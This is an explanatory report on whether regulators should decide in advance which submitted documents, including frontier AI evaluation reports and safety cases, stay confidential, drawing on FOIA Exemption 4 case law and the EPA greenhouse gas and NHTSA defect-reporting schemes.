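# Deciding in advance which AI safety documents a regulator keeps confidential

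## What it means to decide confidentiality before documents are submitted

Regulators require companies to submit documents that the companies would often rather keep private, such as a carmaker's defect reports or a drug company's trial data. The regulator has to decide which parts the public may read. One way is a case-by-case determination, which is a ruling on one submitter's secrecy claim for one submission, made after it arrives. The other is a category scheme, a published set of rules that assigns kinds of information to public or confidential treatment before anyone submits them.

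The choice now arises in practice for artificial intelligence. Since 2025, laws in the United States and Europe have begun to require developers of the most capable AI models to give officials documents about catastrophic risk. These documents contain material that the public has reason to see, but also trade secrets and sometimes details that could help an attacker.

### One report, two procedures

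Suppose a developer files an evaluation report with a US federal agency. An evaluation report describes tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and gives the results. This one covers a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. It contains the scores, the method, the test tasks and the names of the outside experts who reviewed the tasks.

When an agency decides confidentiality case by case, the developer first marks the passages it wants kept secret. One agency's rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Policy and procedure*, requires a good-faith effort to do so at submission or within a reasonable time afterwards. The marking is only a claim, and the agency may not rule on it for years. A journalist may then request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the 1966 statute gives any person a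 right, enforceable in court, to obtain federal agency records, except for portions that fall under one of nine exemptions.

The agency now asks the developer for its views. The Department of Justice's 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, describes this as a long-standing step. The developer has to justify its claim with facts. In the cases collected in the Department's guide, judges looked at whether the company restricted internal access, marked its documents, used confidentiality agreements or had already disclosed the information. In 2021 one court rejected a set of submitters' objections as hearsay because nearly all were neither notarised nor made under penalty of perjury. The agency then rules on the claim, redacts the passages it accepts as confidential and releases the rest. The journalist can sue for more of the material, and the developer can sue to stop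 the release. The process starts again when the developer files a report on its next model.

Under a category scheme, the agency decides most of what is confidential before the report exists. Its rules might make the scores and method public, keep the test tasks confidential and protect the reviewers' names as personal data. The developer fills in a template that separates these parts. Agency staff check that each passage is under the right heading and publish the public part. When the journalist asks for the report, staff can send a copy of that part and cite the rule. People still argue over competitive harm or misuse, but they do so while the agency is drafting the rule, when rival developers, researchers and the press can join in. Disputes about an individual file are then limited to whether a passage belongs in a particular category.

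Between the two procedures lies the class determination, a single agency ruling that settles the confidentiality of every submission of a stated kind.

### Safety cases

Evaluation reports often serve as evidence in a safety case, a document in which a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a stated use and supports each step with evidence. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might write one for an AI model. A safety case covers one system in one setting, unlike a frontier AI framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks across all its most capable models.

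Buhl and colleagues' sketch starts from the claim that a model anyone with a free account can use does not pose unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to, and breaks this argument down into particular abilities that the model must lack. The evidence includes an evaluation report with its method, results and test script, a record of the experts the developer consulted, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

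How much confidentiality limits a reader depends on which part of the safety case the agency withholds. A reader can still follow the reasoning without the experts' names, but needs the test results to check whether the model lacks the abilities in question. Being able to check matters because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, critics in other industries have accused safety cases of giving false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

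### The choices every scheme makes

Anyone drafting a category scheme must choose whether it classifies whole documents, sections, or data elements, which are single reportable items such as a number or a form field. The US Environmental Protection Agency decides confidentiality by data element for greenhouse gas reports. EU law instead has general presumptions of confidentiality, which let an institution refuse access to a whole kind of document without examining each one.

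Large units are easy to administer, but they keep harmless material confidential along with the sensitive. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), which concerned a different FOIA exemption, the one that protects confidential law enforcement sources. The government wanted courts to presume that every source who helps the FBI in a criminal investigation is confidential. According to the Department of Justice's account, the Court refused because what sources tell the FBI ranges from extremely sensitive to routine. But it accepted that more narrowly defined circumstances could support an inference of confidentiality. The contents of a safety case also vary in sensitivity, from the experts' names to the test script, which counts against treating it as one item.

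The scheme also has to state the ground for keeping information secret. The familiar ground is protecting confidential business information, which is commercial or technical information that the law lets a regulator withhold to protect the submitter. Another is privacy, which covers the named reviewers. A third is security, which for AI documents mostly concerns information hazards, the risk of harm from true information reaching people who could misuse it. A developer can give up its own commercial secret by publishing it, but its consent does not make a working attack method less dangerous. If an agency marks a passage "confidential" without recording why, it will have trouble telling years later whether the reason still holds.

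A legislature can write the confidential categories into a statute or let an agency define them. It can also let developers decide first by making their own redactions, with the agency objecting where it disagrees.

Drafters cannot foresee every item, so the scheme needs a default rule for information that no category covers. Because developers keep inventing new tests, a good deal of material may fall under that rule, and the public record will then differ greatly depending on whether the default is secrecy or publication.

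Finally, each confidentiality status needs a review trigger, which is a date or event that obliges the regulator to reconsider it. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once the AI model exceeds those buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. A regulator could use the same event to trigger a review of confidentiality.

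### Exemption 4 and its three tests

In the United States, most commercial secrecy claims rely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has defined trade secrets narrowly since 1983, requiring a direct relationship between the secret and the productive process. In 2001 it held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described only the end product. By the same reasoning, a model's test scores would not count as trade secrets, though the method used to train it might.

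Everything else has to qualify as commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. Safety documents do not always count as commercial. The Department of Justice guide cites differing rulings on corporate compliance programmes. A Washington judge found in 2018 that a company's account of how it implemented one was commercial, while a New York judge declined in 2021 to find the same about Volkswagen's. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because disclosing it would have harmful commercial consequences. A safety case is largely an account of precautions, so a developer could not assume that it would count as commercial.

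Exemption 4 also requires that information be "obtained from a person", which excludes information that the government generates itself. A court applied that rule in 1969 to tests that government staff had run on hearing aids. If a public institute tested a model with its own staff and equipment, the exemption would probably not cover the resulting data, although it could cover any details from the developer that the institute repeated.

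The hardest word has been "confidential", which FOIA does not define. Three decisions gave it three meanings.

In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or would cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. Later courts added harm to the effectiveness of a government programme as a third ground. Under this test, agencies had to predict the harm that release would cause and prove that prediction.

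*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) concerned safety reports that an institute of nuclear power operators had given to the regulator. The D.C. Circuit kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must provide. For information they volunteer, it created an easier test, which let the agency withhold anything the submitter did not customarily release to the public. An evaluation report shared under a voluntary agreement would have received much stronger protection than the same report filed under a legal duty.

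The Supreme Court abolished this distinction in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The requester wanted to know how much each shop had taken in food stamps, now called SNAP. The Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of over 321,000 retailers but withheld the sales figures. After a two-day trial under *National Parks*, the district court found the predicted harm speculative and ordered release. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case and won by 6 votes to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority consulted dictionaries from the time of the Act, found that "confidential" meant private or secret, and dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm. It held that information qualifies at least where the owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives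 it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is necessary.

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, updated in November 2022, sets out how agencies decide whether information is confidential. An official holding the developer's evaluation report would first ask whether the developer customarily keeps such information private. If it does not, the information is not confidential. If it does, and the government expressly or impliedly promised secrecy, the information is confidential. If there was no promise, the official asks whether the government had indicated that it would publish the information. If it had, the information is normally not confidential, unless there is a sufficient countervailing factor. If the government gave no indication either way, the developer's own practice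 is enough to make the information confidential.

An agency that receives safety documents without announcing a policy has in effect chosen to keep secret any commercial information the developer keeps private. Announcing a policy can change the outcome. The Department of Justice accepts both regulations and general website notices as express assurances of confidentiality, and in *Argus Leader* the assurance came from the Department of Agriculture's own regulations. The Department of Justice also accepts that if an agency announces in advance that it will publish information, the information loses its confidential character on submission. Several district courts agreed in 2020 and 2021, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. Under this reading, a category scheme helps determine whether Exemption 4 applies at all, as well as speeding up its application.

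In his partial dissent, Justice Breyer argued that FOIA is a tool for examining the relationship between government and business, and that it should not become unavailable whenever the two want it to be. His objection exposes the weakness in this arrangement, because promising secrecy for whole categories of documents is roughly that kind of agreement. Publishing the rule in draft and hearing objections lets outsiders contest it, which they cannot do when an official reassures a company by email.

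A promise of confidentiality is also not enough to withhold a document. FOIA separately requires agencies to foresee harm from disclosure, and in the cases through 2022 that the Department of Justice surveys, courts disagreed about what this means for Exemption 4. The federal appeals court in New York and district judges in Washington looked for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which brings back some of the old test. A California district court considered the loss of privacy sufficient harm. Agencies must also prove that submitters keep the information private. In *Argus Leader*, testimony from three retail chains and a trade association officer served as evidence for about 321,000 shops, but in 2022 a judge refused to accept an agency's own impressions of how an industry viewed its information.

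### When a statute names the document

A legislature can name the protected material itself. An official then only has to decide whether a document fits the statute's words, and doesn't need to ask how the developer treats its reports or what anyone promised. FOIA's Exemption 3 gives effect to such statutes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2003), one department could rely on another statute to withhold material only if that statute absolutely prohibited disclosure, set criteria for the decision or identified particular types of material.

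Even a statute's wording may not cover the records an agency wants to withhold. The Department of Agriculture originally withheld its food stamp figures under both exemptions, relying for Exemption 3 on a statute that protects certain data from the programme. A district court accepted that argument in 2012, but the appeals court held in 2014 that the statute did not cover the figures. The department then had only the general exemption to rely on, and the litigation continued for five more years. A statutory category gives firmer protection than an agency ruling, but only the legislature can fix a gap in it.

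### Suits to stop release

If the agency rejects a developer's confidentiality claim, the developer can bring a reverse FOIA suit. The Department of Justice describes this as a suit in which the company that supplied the information seeks to prevent the agency from giving it to someone else, whereas in the usual FOIA case a requester sues for disclosure.

The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler tried to stop the release of information it had filed as a government contractor. It argued before the Supreme Court that FOIA itself barred disclosure, and that release would be inconsistent with the Trade Secrets Act. The Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose certain business information in a manner "not authorized by law".

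Chrysler lost the first argument because Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Third Circuit appeals court explained this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979), when the case returned to it. A company can instead seek review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency decisions. The court works from the agency's record, so a developer needs to get its evidence into that record before the agency rules. Chrysler did better on the Trade Secrets Act. The Supreme Court held that the Act applied to the agencies and that their disclosure regulations did not amount to authorisation by law.

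Because of that last holding, an agency that writes a list of public categories cannot assume that its own rule will authorise the release of a trade secret; it may need a statute behind the rule. Advance notice offers another route. If an agency announces that it will publish certain information before anyone submits it, that information may never become "confidential", and according to a congressional report from the 1970s, the Trade Secrets Act does not justify withholding what Exemption 4 leaves unprotected. Courts have not settled how far this route extends. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, but *Argus Leader* has since widened the exemption, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether the Act and the exemption still have the same scope.

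A company can also challenge disclosure without waiting for a journalist's request. In *Bartholdi Cable Co. v. FCC* (1997), which the Department of Justice lists among its examples, a company challenged an order to disclose information publicly, which the communications regulator had issued under its licensing requirements. Advance rules may reduce the number of such suits, but one successful challenge to the rules could invalidate a category for every submitter.

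### Expected gains and costs

Supporters of advance categories expect them to make outcomes predictable. A developer that knows which parts of a report the agency will publish can write those parts for readers and put sensitive detail elsewhere, and a researcher knows what to look for. If the promise of secrecy is credible, the developer may also be more candid in the confidential part. The majority in *Argus Leader* thought Congress had this sort of cooperation in mind. Supporters also expect faster publication, because the agency would not need new letters and affidavits for each file. They expect less bargaining too, because an official applying a rule has less room to trade a redaction for a company's goodwill.

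Deciding confidentiality in advance does not guarantee speed or predictability. An agency may spend years writing its categories and still face disputes, as companies argue over which category a passage belongs in. Developers may also move awkward findings into whichever section the rules keep secret. One can judge whether past schemes were fast and predictable by looking at how long the rules took to write, how many disputes remained, and how often the agency had to amend the rules.

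The drawbacks of deciding in advance come from having less information. An official ruling on a submitted report can read it, but someone drafting a category has to imagine the documents it will cover. Some harmless items will be kept secret, and some that help an attacker will be made public. The second error is harder to undo, since a regulator can release a withheld passage later but cannot recall a published one. Rules also outlast the conditions in which they were written. The regulations behind the assurance in *Argus Leader* went back to at least 1978 and still helped keep shops' food stamp figures secret in 2019.

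## Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States: a ruling for each data field

In October 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring large emitters of greenhouse gases to report to it every year. The rule covers power stations, refineries, cement works and landfills, as well as companies that supply fuels and industrial gases. Companies fill in a form with set fields, many of them single numbers, and EPA has decided in advance, for most fields, whether the public may see them. This was easier than in many other schemes because EPA could list almost every item before any company submitted it. EPA still postponed its hardest decision for four years, then found a way to avoid making it.

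### Why EPA stopped waiting for claims

EPA normally rules on secrecy claims one at a time. When it consulted on the reporting rule in 2009, industry groups said that much of the required data, such as production figures, was confidential. Other respondents wanted all of it public. EPA promised to settle the question through a separate consultation, which it opened on 7 July 2010 with its *Proposed Confidentiality Determinations for Data Required Under the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting*.

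The proposal rejects case-by-case determinations because of the volume of data. EPA expected more than 10,000 reporters, and the forms contained over 1,500 data elements (over 1,900 by the final rule). Under the usual procedure, EPA staff would have to assess a written justification for every claimed field from every reporter, and do so again each year, even when a company repeated the same claim about the same field. EPA concluded that the data would reach the public, and the states drawing up climate policy, too late to be very useful. This was a forecast, since EPA had not tried both procedures on the same data.

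EPA compared the programme with its Toxics Release Inventory, for which it rules on claims individually even though about 22,000 facilities report. Companies can claim only one field in those reports as a trade secret, the name of the chemical, and fewer than 20 companies a year usually do so. Individual rulings can therefore be practical even with many reporters, but they were difficult for greenhouse gas reports because companies were likely to consider many of the fields sensitive.

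Companies disagreed about the plan. According to EPA's *Confidentiality Determinations for Data Required Under the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule*, the final rule of 26 May 2011, many respondents supported it. Some pointed out that competitors could no longer force them to defend their data repeatedly, and one said that small firms unfamiliar with the claims procedure would no longer be at a disadvantage. Others wanted to keep the right to make their own claims, even at greater expense. They argued that each facility's circumstances are unique and that EPA cannot weigh the harm to one plant when it rules on a whole category. Some also questioned whether EPA had the power to make such rulings.

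EPA based its power to rule this way on its existing regulation on class determinations, which allows a single ruling where it serves a useful purpose and the items share characteristics that lead to the same treatment. EPA defended the process as fair because companies had 60 days to comment and could read its reasoning first. Under the ordinary procedure, they have 15 days to justify a claim and don't know what EPA thinks. To the objection about individual circumstances, EPA answered that nobody had shown that a company would know more about a field's sensitivity when it filed than it did during the consultation.

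Much of EPA's case depends on that last answer. It is persuasive for a cement plant that reports the same quantities every year, but would be less so for a form whose contents change between filings. EPA also accepted that the answer did not hold for a handful of fields, where companies showed that conditions varied significantly among reporters, and it made no advance ruling on those.

### From fields to categories

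EPA first sorted the data elements into 22 categories of similar items, 11 for facilities that emit gases directly and 11 for suppliers. For example, one category covers the information that identifies a facility, and another covers the raw materials it consumed.

EPA then asked whether each category was "emission data". The Clean Air Act requires EPA to publish the information it collects under the relevant section unless a company shows that release would reveal trade secrets, which EPA reads as including confidential business information. The Act excludes emission data from that protection, so a company cannot keep such data secret even if publication would seriously harm it.

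EPA's regulations define emission data as information necessary to determine the identity, amount, frequency or concentration of what a source has emitted. The definition also includes a general description of the source, to the extent needed to identify it and distinguish it from others. It also covers the emissions a source is authorised to produce, but EPA did not apply that part because no greenhouse gas limits applied to these facilities. None of the supplier categories met the definition, because the fuel or gas a supplier sells causes emissions later, when somebody uses it.

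For everything else, EPA applied its ordinary criteria for confidential business information, except that it did not require companies to claim confidentiality or show that they protected the information. No company had yet filed anything, so EPA assumed that every company would do both. This favoured companies, because careless ones received the same protection as careful ones. EPA then looked at whether outsiders could already obtain the information and whether its release was likely to substantially harm a company's competitive position.

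EPA had proposed a single ruling for most categories, but respondents persuaded it that some categories mixed sensitive and harmless items. The next major final rule on the subject, EPA (2012), lists 16 categories with one ruling each and five with a separate ruling for each data element. Of the 16, four are emission data, another four are public because they do not qualify as confidential, and eight are confidential. One further category, inputs to emission equations, had no ruling.

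Finally, EPA amended its regulations so that staff can release or withhold a field according to the ruling on that field, without notifying the company again or waiting for it to claim confidentiality. Staff keep confidential fields off EPA's website and withhold them from people who request them under FOIA.

EPA can still publish totals and averages drawn from confidential fields if they meet criteria it announced in June 2014. EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting* describes these criteria. At least four facilities or suppliers with no common owner or operator must contribute to a total. No single owner, and no two owners together, may account for more than a set percentage of it. EPA keeps those percentages secret. EPA must also confirm that nobody could work out a company's figure by combining the total with other available data.

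### What the rulings look like

EPA publishes the results in a long table with one row for each data element. The entries below come from the February 2018 version for facilities that emit gases directly (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2018). Several concern adipic acid, a chemical used to make nylon, whose production releases nitrous oxide.

| Data element | Status |
|---|---|
| Annual nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production | Emission data, so public |
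| Number of technologies used to reduce those emissions | Not confidential |
| Annual quantity of cyclohexane used to make adipic acid | Confidential |
| Annual ammonia production at an ammonia plant | Confidential |
| Group to which certain fluorinated heat transfer fluids belong | No determination |

The public can therefore see how much nitrous oxide an adipic acid plant emits and how many control technologies it uses, but not how much cyclohexane it consumes. This lets readers compare plants by total emissions, but not use cyclohexane consumption to judge how efficiently each one runs.

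The scheme's default is "no determination," which means that EPA decides a field's status facility by facility under its ordinary procedure. EPA had planned the same treatment for the free-form supporting papers that adipic and nitric acid plants send when they ask to use a different measurement method. These papers might include process designs or site plans, and EPA said that it could not predict their exact nature with certainty. That uncertainty made an advance ruling harder for these papers than for a number in a field.

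Some rulings treat parts of a single written explanation differently. *Final Data Category Assignments and Confidentiality Determinations* (Bacanskas, 2012), a memorandum from EPA's Climate Change Division, includes an example from electronics manufacturing. Under the reporting rule, manufacturers that ask for more time to meet the monitoring requirements must explain how and when they will obtain the necessary data or services. EPA split this requirement into two data elements and made the "how" public and the "when" confidential.

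An oil and gas respondent questioned a similar ruling on dates, arguing that installing monitoring equipment would interrupt production only briefly. EPA kept the ruling because competitors who knew when a site would produce less could adjust their prices to take advantage. The date presumably loses commercial value once the work is finished. According to the 2010 proposal, a field remains confidential for as long as it meets the criteria. However, no date or event obliges EPA to check whether it still does.

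### The dispute over inputs to emission equations

Many facilities calculate their greenhouse gas emissions with equations that the reporting rule prescribes, instead of measuring them at the chimney. A plant might multiply the amount of fuel it burned by the fuel's energy content and by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. EPA calls the numbers used in these equations "inputs to emission equations."

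In July 2010 EPA proposed to treat all inputs as emission data, following the wording of its own definition. A facility that uses an equation cannot determine the amount it emitted without the inputs, so they are "necessary to determine" that amount and the law requires their publication. EPA asked respondents whether a narrower reading would be legally sound.

Under the proposal, EPA would keep production figures and data on raw materials confidential unless they were inputs, in which case it would publish them. Awkwardly, whether the public could see a plant's output would then depend on the equation the plant used.

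Many companies objected that publishing the inputs would damage their competitive position. Supporters of the proposal replied that publishing them would build public confidence in the reports' accuracy. Both arguments were reasonable, because the numbers needed to check an emissions total can also reveal how a factory runs.

Some companies also complained that EPA had fixed the calculation methods in 2009 and consulted on confidentiality only afterwards. Some said they had argued for mass balance equations, which track the materials entering and leaving a process, because they believed the inputs would remain secret. Others said they would have supported checks by an independent verifier had they known that EPA might publish their data. EPA rejected the complaint because its 2009 proposal had stated that emission data could not be confidential, and its definition of emission data dated from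 1976. Even so, the best way to collect and check information can depend on who will see it, so a regulator that designs a form before deciding what will be confidential may have to redesign it.

EPA suggested that continuous monitors could ease the conflict, because a facility that measures its emissions directly has fewer inputs to report. One respondent wanted EPA to require monitors from any company that wished to withhold sensitive data. Others said that monitors would cost too much at sites with many chimneys. Some respondents also said that fluorochemical producers' emissions would be difficult to monitor, because a monitor would have to detect many different gases and withstand highly corrosive acids.

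EPA then postponed the decision. On 27 December 2010 it briefly deferred the reporting of inputs, proposed a longer deferral and asked companies for evidence of harm from disclosure. It wanted to finish its evaluation before collecting the data, to avoid the irreparable harm that companies said publication could cause. In August 2011 it set new reporting deadlines of 31 March 2013 for some inputs and 31 March 2015 for others.

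During this work EPA found that it had put 69 data elements in the wrong category. Many of the errors came from small differences between what a facility measures and what it reports. For example, a refinery must take daily or weekly measurements of the carbon content of the waste gas it burns off. It uses those measurements in its equation but reports only the annual average. Because the average never enters the equation, EPA decided it was not an input. EPA moved all 69 elements to other categories and applied the rulings for similar data in those categories.

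### What the Inputs Verification Tool checks

EPA settled the practical side of the dispute with a final rule on 24 October 2014, after examining the inputs for disclosure concerns. The rule covers 23 of the reporting rule's subparts, or industry sections. Facilities report an input in the normal way unless EPA found a possible concern, in which case they enter the number into the Inputs Verification Tool, part of EPA's online reporting system.

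When a facility submits its report, the software uses the inputs to run verification checks. EPA does not collect the inputs, and according to its 2018 table, the online system does not retain them. EPA keeps the emissions totals and the other fields that the facility has to report. A facility that does not report its inputs must meet stricter record-keeping and reporting requirements. A facility with no disclosure concerns can choose to report them.

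EPA requires some facilities to report a quantity that others may keep within the tool. For example, a facility that uses the simplest calculation method must account for the total amount of each fuel it burned. It reports that amount to EPA if it includes a sizeable electricity generator whose owner charges prices set by a public utility commission. Otherwise, it may keep the amount within the tool. EPA presumably saw less risk of competitive harm where a commission controls prices.

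The tool protects inputs more firmly than a confidentiality ruling would, because EPA has no copy to release by mistake or defend in court. But it also limits later scrutiny. A journalist cannot get the inputs through a FOIA request to EPA, and EPA staff who doubt an old total would need the facility's records to repeat the calculation. Automated checks on the numbers a facility enters also cannot establish whether it measured its fuel correctly.

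EPA avoided ruling on whether the inputs were emission data. If it ruled that they were, it would have to publish any it collected, and if it ruled that they were not, it would have to explain why they fell outside a definition that seemed to cover them. In February 2018, more than seven years after its first proposal, EPA still had no final determination for the inputs.

### How long the rules took and how often they changed

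EPA completed its first batch of rulings in less than 11 months, from the proposal in July 2010 to the final rule in May 2011. That rule settled the status of fields in 34 subparts, except the inputs.

It left out eight subparts, including those on electronics manufacturing and on oil and gas. EPA had proposed confidentiality rulings for these industries while it was still drafting their reporting requirements, expecting any revised field to fit an existing category. But the final requirements contained about 300 new data elements and different calculation methods. EPA accepted that companies should be able to comment again, and said it planned to finish before those industries' reporting deadline of 31 March 2012. It published new proposals in January and February 2012, and issued the final rule for seven of the eight subparts on 13 August, 25 months after the first proposal.

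Other amendments added 24 data elements after the July 2010 proposals. EPA placed them in existing categories without a separate consultation because respondents had already had the chance to comment on the same types of data. One of the main advantages of categories over a simple list of fields is that a well-defined category can cover fields added later, provided they resemble the old ones. EPA still had to publish a ruling for each addition in a final rule.

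EPA's *Historical CBI Rulemaking Actions* lists many such updates, which EPA often made because it had changed what companies must report. That list and EPA's other published list together show 11 final rules containing confidentiality determinations between May 2011 and December 2016. One of these rules, from November 2014, also revised the status of an existing field. EPA introduced the Inputs Verification Tool in a 2014 rule, more than four years after the original proposal on inputs.

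In 2012 the Semiconductor Industry Association was negotiating with EPA over how chipmakers should calculate emissions from their manufacturing recipes. EPA had intended to leave the disputed fields out of its confidentiality proposal but accidentally included a few, an error it attributed to the number and complexity of the data elements. It removed them from the final rule. It also declined to rule on a plant's annual manufacturing capacity, partly because that figure is more sensitive for some reporters than for others.

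Chipmakers argued that competitors could reconstruct their recipes from the annual emissions of each fluorinated gas, broken down by type of process. EPA answered that these figures were emission data and had to be public. It added that competitors would need further information to reconstruct a recipe, particularly some of the inputs whose reporting it had deferred, and promised to consider how sensitive the deferred fields would be in combination with others. Field-by-field rulings handle such combinations poorly, because a field that reveals little on its own may become sensitive when EPA publishes another one years later.

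EPA rejected other objections because the reported data were not detailed enough to reveal sensitive information. For example, an oil and gas respondent asked EPA to keep data on exploratory wells confidential for at least 24 months. EPA refused, noting that companies report totals for a whole basin or type of well and do not identify which wells are exploratory. A competitor could learn how many wells a company had tested in a basin but not what it had found in any one of them.

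Companies had until 25 July 2011, about 60 days after publication, to challenge that year's rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. They could generally rely only on objections that someone had raised during the consultation. A company that ignored the draft could therefore lose its chance to contest a decision that would determine how EPA treated its data for years.

### *Argus Leader* and the 2025 proposal

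EPA had ruled on non-emission data by asking whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, a requirement that *Argus Leader* removed from Exemption 4 in 2019. The decision also put more weight on whether companies protected the data, and in 2010 EPA had assumed that they did.

EPA responded by proposing amendments in June 2022. It kept its approach to equation inputs and to emission data, which the Clean Air Act makes public regardless of the test for confidentiality. For other new or revised fields, it stopped relying on its rulings for whole categories and instead asked whether reporters customarily and actually treat each field as private. EPA still made these decisions in advance and for all reporters at once.

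In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting duty for most industries and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas sector. This would reduce public access far more than any change in confidentiality status, because EPA would no longer receive the reports from which it publishes data. EPA could stop collecting the data without breaching the emission-data rule, which only requires it to publish what it collects under the Act.

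## Vehicle defect data in the United States: class determinations and their defence in court

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began making class determinations for its safety data in 2003, eight years before EPA finished its first batch. Like EPA, it receives standard electronic forms from hundreds of companies, but these concern possible defects in cars, tyres and child seats, so drivers have an obvious interest in seeing them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the determinations in court, so a federal judge had to rule on whether an agency may decide confidentiality by category and what procedure it must follow.

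### The early warning reports

When a manufacturer concludes that a product has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and the owners, and it normally repairs the defect free of charge. Before 2000, NHTSA often had little information about possible defects until a manufacturer reached that conclusion. It received complaints from owners and copies of the bulletins that manufacturers issued to dealers. According to NHTSA's proposed rule of October 2006, this information was not enough to identify defects in Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, and many people died before the agency opened an investigation. Congress responded in November 2000 with the TREAD Act, which let NHTSA demand information that might reveal defects earlier.

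NHTSA set out the reporting duties in July 2002. Its *Confidential Business Information* (2007), the final rule on which of these data it keeps secret, describes what companies send. Every quarter, the larger manufacturers of vehicles and tyres, and all manufacturers of child seats, report production numbers, claims about deaths and injuries, and the numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints and paid warranty claims, depending on the product. They also report the number of field reports, which are written accounts of a malfunction or other performance problem from the company's own staff, dealers or fleet customers, and send copies of some of them. Tyre companies list their "common green" tyres, which share the same internal specifications but may have different treads and brand names.

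Most entries are counts, such as the number of warranty claims a carmaker paid for the steering of a particular model and model year. The carmaker reports the same count for 17 other systems and components, and for fires and rollovers. NHTSA asked for complaints of all kinds, not only those about safety, because manufacturers often took a narrower view than it did of what counts as a safety problem. Its staff search the numbers for unusual patterns and may then ask the manufacturer for more information.

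### Why NHTSA ruled by class

Between 2004 and the end of 2006, about 60 manufacturers of light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million consumer complaints, and sent over half a million field report documents. But the number of companies mattered most for confidentiality. NHTSA expected almost all of the 500 or so regular reporters to request confidentiality every quarter, which would have meant about 2,000 requests a year. It estimated its normal load at about 450, a figure that included early warning requests it expected to receive whatever it decided. According to the 2006 proposal, it had received 276 requests in the year to June 2006.

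NHTSA withholds information while a confidentiality claim is pending, so a backlog would have kept information secret even where the claim was weak. It would also have delayed the release of documents from defect investigations, which companies submit separately. An agency with too few officials can therefore withhold more by ruling on each claim individually than by ruling on whole classes, although individual review may seem more favourable to disclosure.

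NHTSA also doubted that the examination would achieve much. It expected that different staff would read different arguments about the same field and reach inconsistent results, and that small companies with no experience of the procedure would struggle most. Manufacturers would learn which arguments worked and repeat them every quarter. Since all companies in a sector use the same template and report on the same components, NHTSA thought it could judge the arguments once.

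As a middle course, NHTSA considered presuming that a class was confidential but still requiring each company to file a claim with reasons. It already treated some documents this way, such as plans for new models, under Appendix B of 49 CFR Part 512, its regulation on confidential business information. Those plans stop being secret when the model goes on sale, and staff sometimes found that a company's press office had already announced what the company was asking NHTSA to protect. NHTSA saw no similar need to check the early warning counts, so it made those classes binding and dropped the requirement to file a claim.

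All the binding classes protect information. In its first rule, NHTSA (2003) refused to create matching classes of data presumed not to be confidential, reasoning that they would duplicate existing law because anything outside a confidential class is already public unless a company makes its own successful claim. This default favours publication, but it gives manufacturers more certainty than researchers. A manufacturer knows that its warranty numbers will stay secret, while a researcher who wants data outside the classes has to wait to see whether anyone files a claim. EPA avoided this imbalance by ruling in advance that some fields were public.

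### What the 2007 rule covered

NHTSA put the commercial classes in Appendix C of Part 512 and a privacy class in Appendix D. The table shows how NHTSA treated each kind of early warning data.

| Early warning data | Treatment | NHTSA's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Production numbers for light vehicles | Outside the confidential class | Already publicly available |
| Production numbers for other vehicles, tyres and child seats | Confidential | Competitors could follow sales and capacity by model |
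| Numbers of consumer complaints | Confidential | Competitors could learn from them, and companies might collect fewer |
| Numbers of warranty claims | Confidential | Competitors could learn from them, and companies might offer less cover |
| Numbers and copies of field reports | Confidential | Competitors could learn from them, and staff might write fewer and less candid ones |
| Lists of common green tyres | Confidential | Competitors could see production and marketing strategies |
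| Reports of deaths and injuries | No ruling, except on part of the vehicle number | Many details already public in court documents and newspapers |
| Numbers of property damage claims | No ruling | Many details already public in court documents and newspapers |
| Last six characters of vehicle identification numbers in death and injury reports | Confidential | Anyone could use the full number to identify the owner |

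Public Citizen objected to the split over production numbers. Light vehicle figures had been public for years, and the group saw no evidence that this had hurt carmakers. NHTSA called this largely a non sequitur, because past publication did not prove that secrecy would have had no value. It gave the example of the first hybrid cars from Honda and Toyota. A rival deciding whether to build a hybrid could have used their production numbers to see which model sold well, without taking the same risk. NHTSA also relied on a truck manufacturers' association, which described a company using competitors' figures to decide whether to offer a petrol engine. These examples show how a rival could benefit, but NHTSA did not show that publication had substantially harmed any light vehicle manufacturer, even though it had years of experience in that industry to examine.

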